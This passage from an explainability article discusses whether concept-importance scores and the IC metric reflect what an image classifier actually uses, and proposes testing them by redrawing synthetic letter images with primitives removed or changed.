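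These results don't show that the importance scores misrepresent the model. The model calculates a class score by multiplying each concept's value by its weight, then adding up the products and a constant, so each product is exactly what that concept contributes. In one example, the top concept for an American redstart was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black. The direction with this name did contribute most to the class score, so the importance score was faithful to the calculation. But the direction evidently responded to something other than a white throat, so its name was wrong.

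The cosine similarity can also change when the predictions don't. Suppose three species all have black eyes, so the annotators' values are 1, 1 and 1, and the model's weights for this concept are −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6. The cosine similarity is −0.99. If we add 1 to each weight, the similarity becomes 0.99, but all class scores for an image shift by the same amount, so the prediction stays the same. A strongly negative value for a feature that most birds share may therefore be weak evidence of how the model tells them apart.

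Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks, not direct measures of how useful an explanation is. Their metric can expose misleading concept names but, like IC, it needs a separate test of what the network uses.

### How to combine such tests with importance correctness

Synthetic data make these tests unusually easy. The researchers have the program that drew the images, so they can draw an image again without one of the letters and fill the space with the usual background. This avoids both holes and unwanted changes by an image generator. A combined test could work as follows:

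1. Extract one set of concepts from a trained network and use it for all importance methods, so that differences in extraction don't affect the comparison.
2. Redraw the test images with each primitive removed or replaced, and measure how much the network's class scores change.
3. Calculate TCAV scores, relative importance and Shapley values for the same concepts.
4. Calculate IC twice, first with the usual answer key and then with one that counts a primitive as important only if changing it had a clear effect on the network.

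The new answer key could reverse the ranking. For the small model from earlier, which relies almost entirely on the B, relative importance would rise from 0.50 to 1.00 and Shapley values would fall from 1.0 to 0.5, while TCAV would stay at 0.

If a method has a high IC with the usual answer key and a low one with the new key, its scores fit the dataset better than they fit the network. The opposite result suggests that the network used a shortcut and that the method described it correctly.

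Changing one primitive at a time isn't always enough to show what a network responds to. Suppose a network answers "B" if it finds a B or fails to find an A. If we erase the B from a class B image, the answer stays the same because there is still no A. If we add an A and keep the B, the answer also stays the same. We have to make both changes to see that the network responds to the letters. The test should therefore include combinations of changes. This is manageable for AB because its four primitives can be changed or left alone in only 16 ways. Some of these images would still be unlike the training data, and someone would have to decide how large an effect counts as clear.

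Redrawing can also separate cues that occupy the same pixels, which masks cannot do. In colorGB, researchers could turn a blue A into a blue B and then into a green B. If only the colour change affects the prediction, a high score for the shape of the A is wrong, even though the concept lies exactly on the letter.
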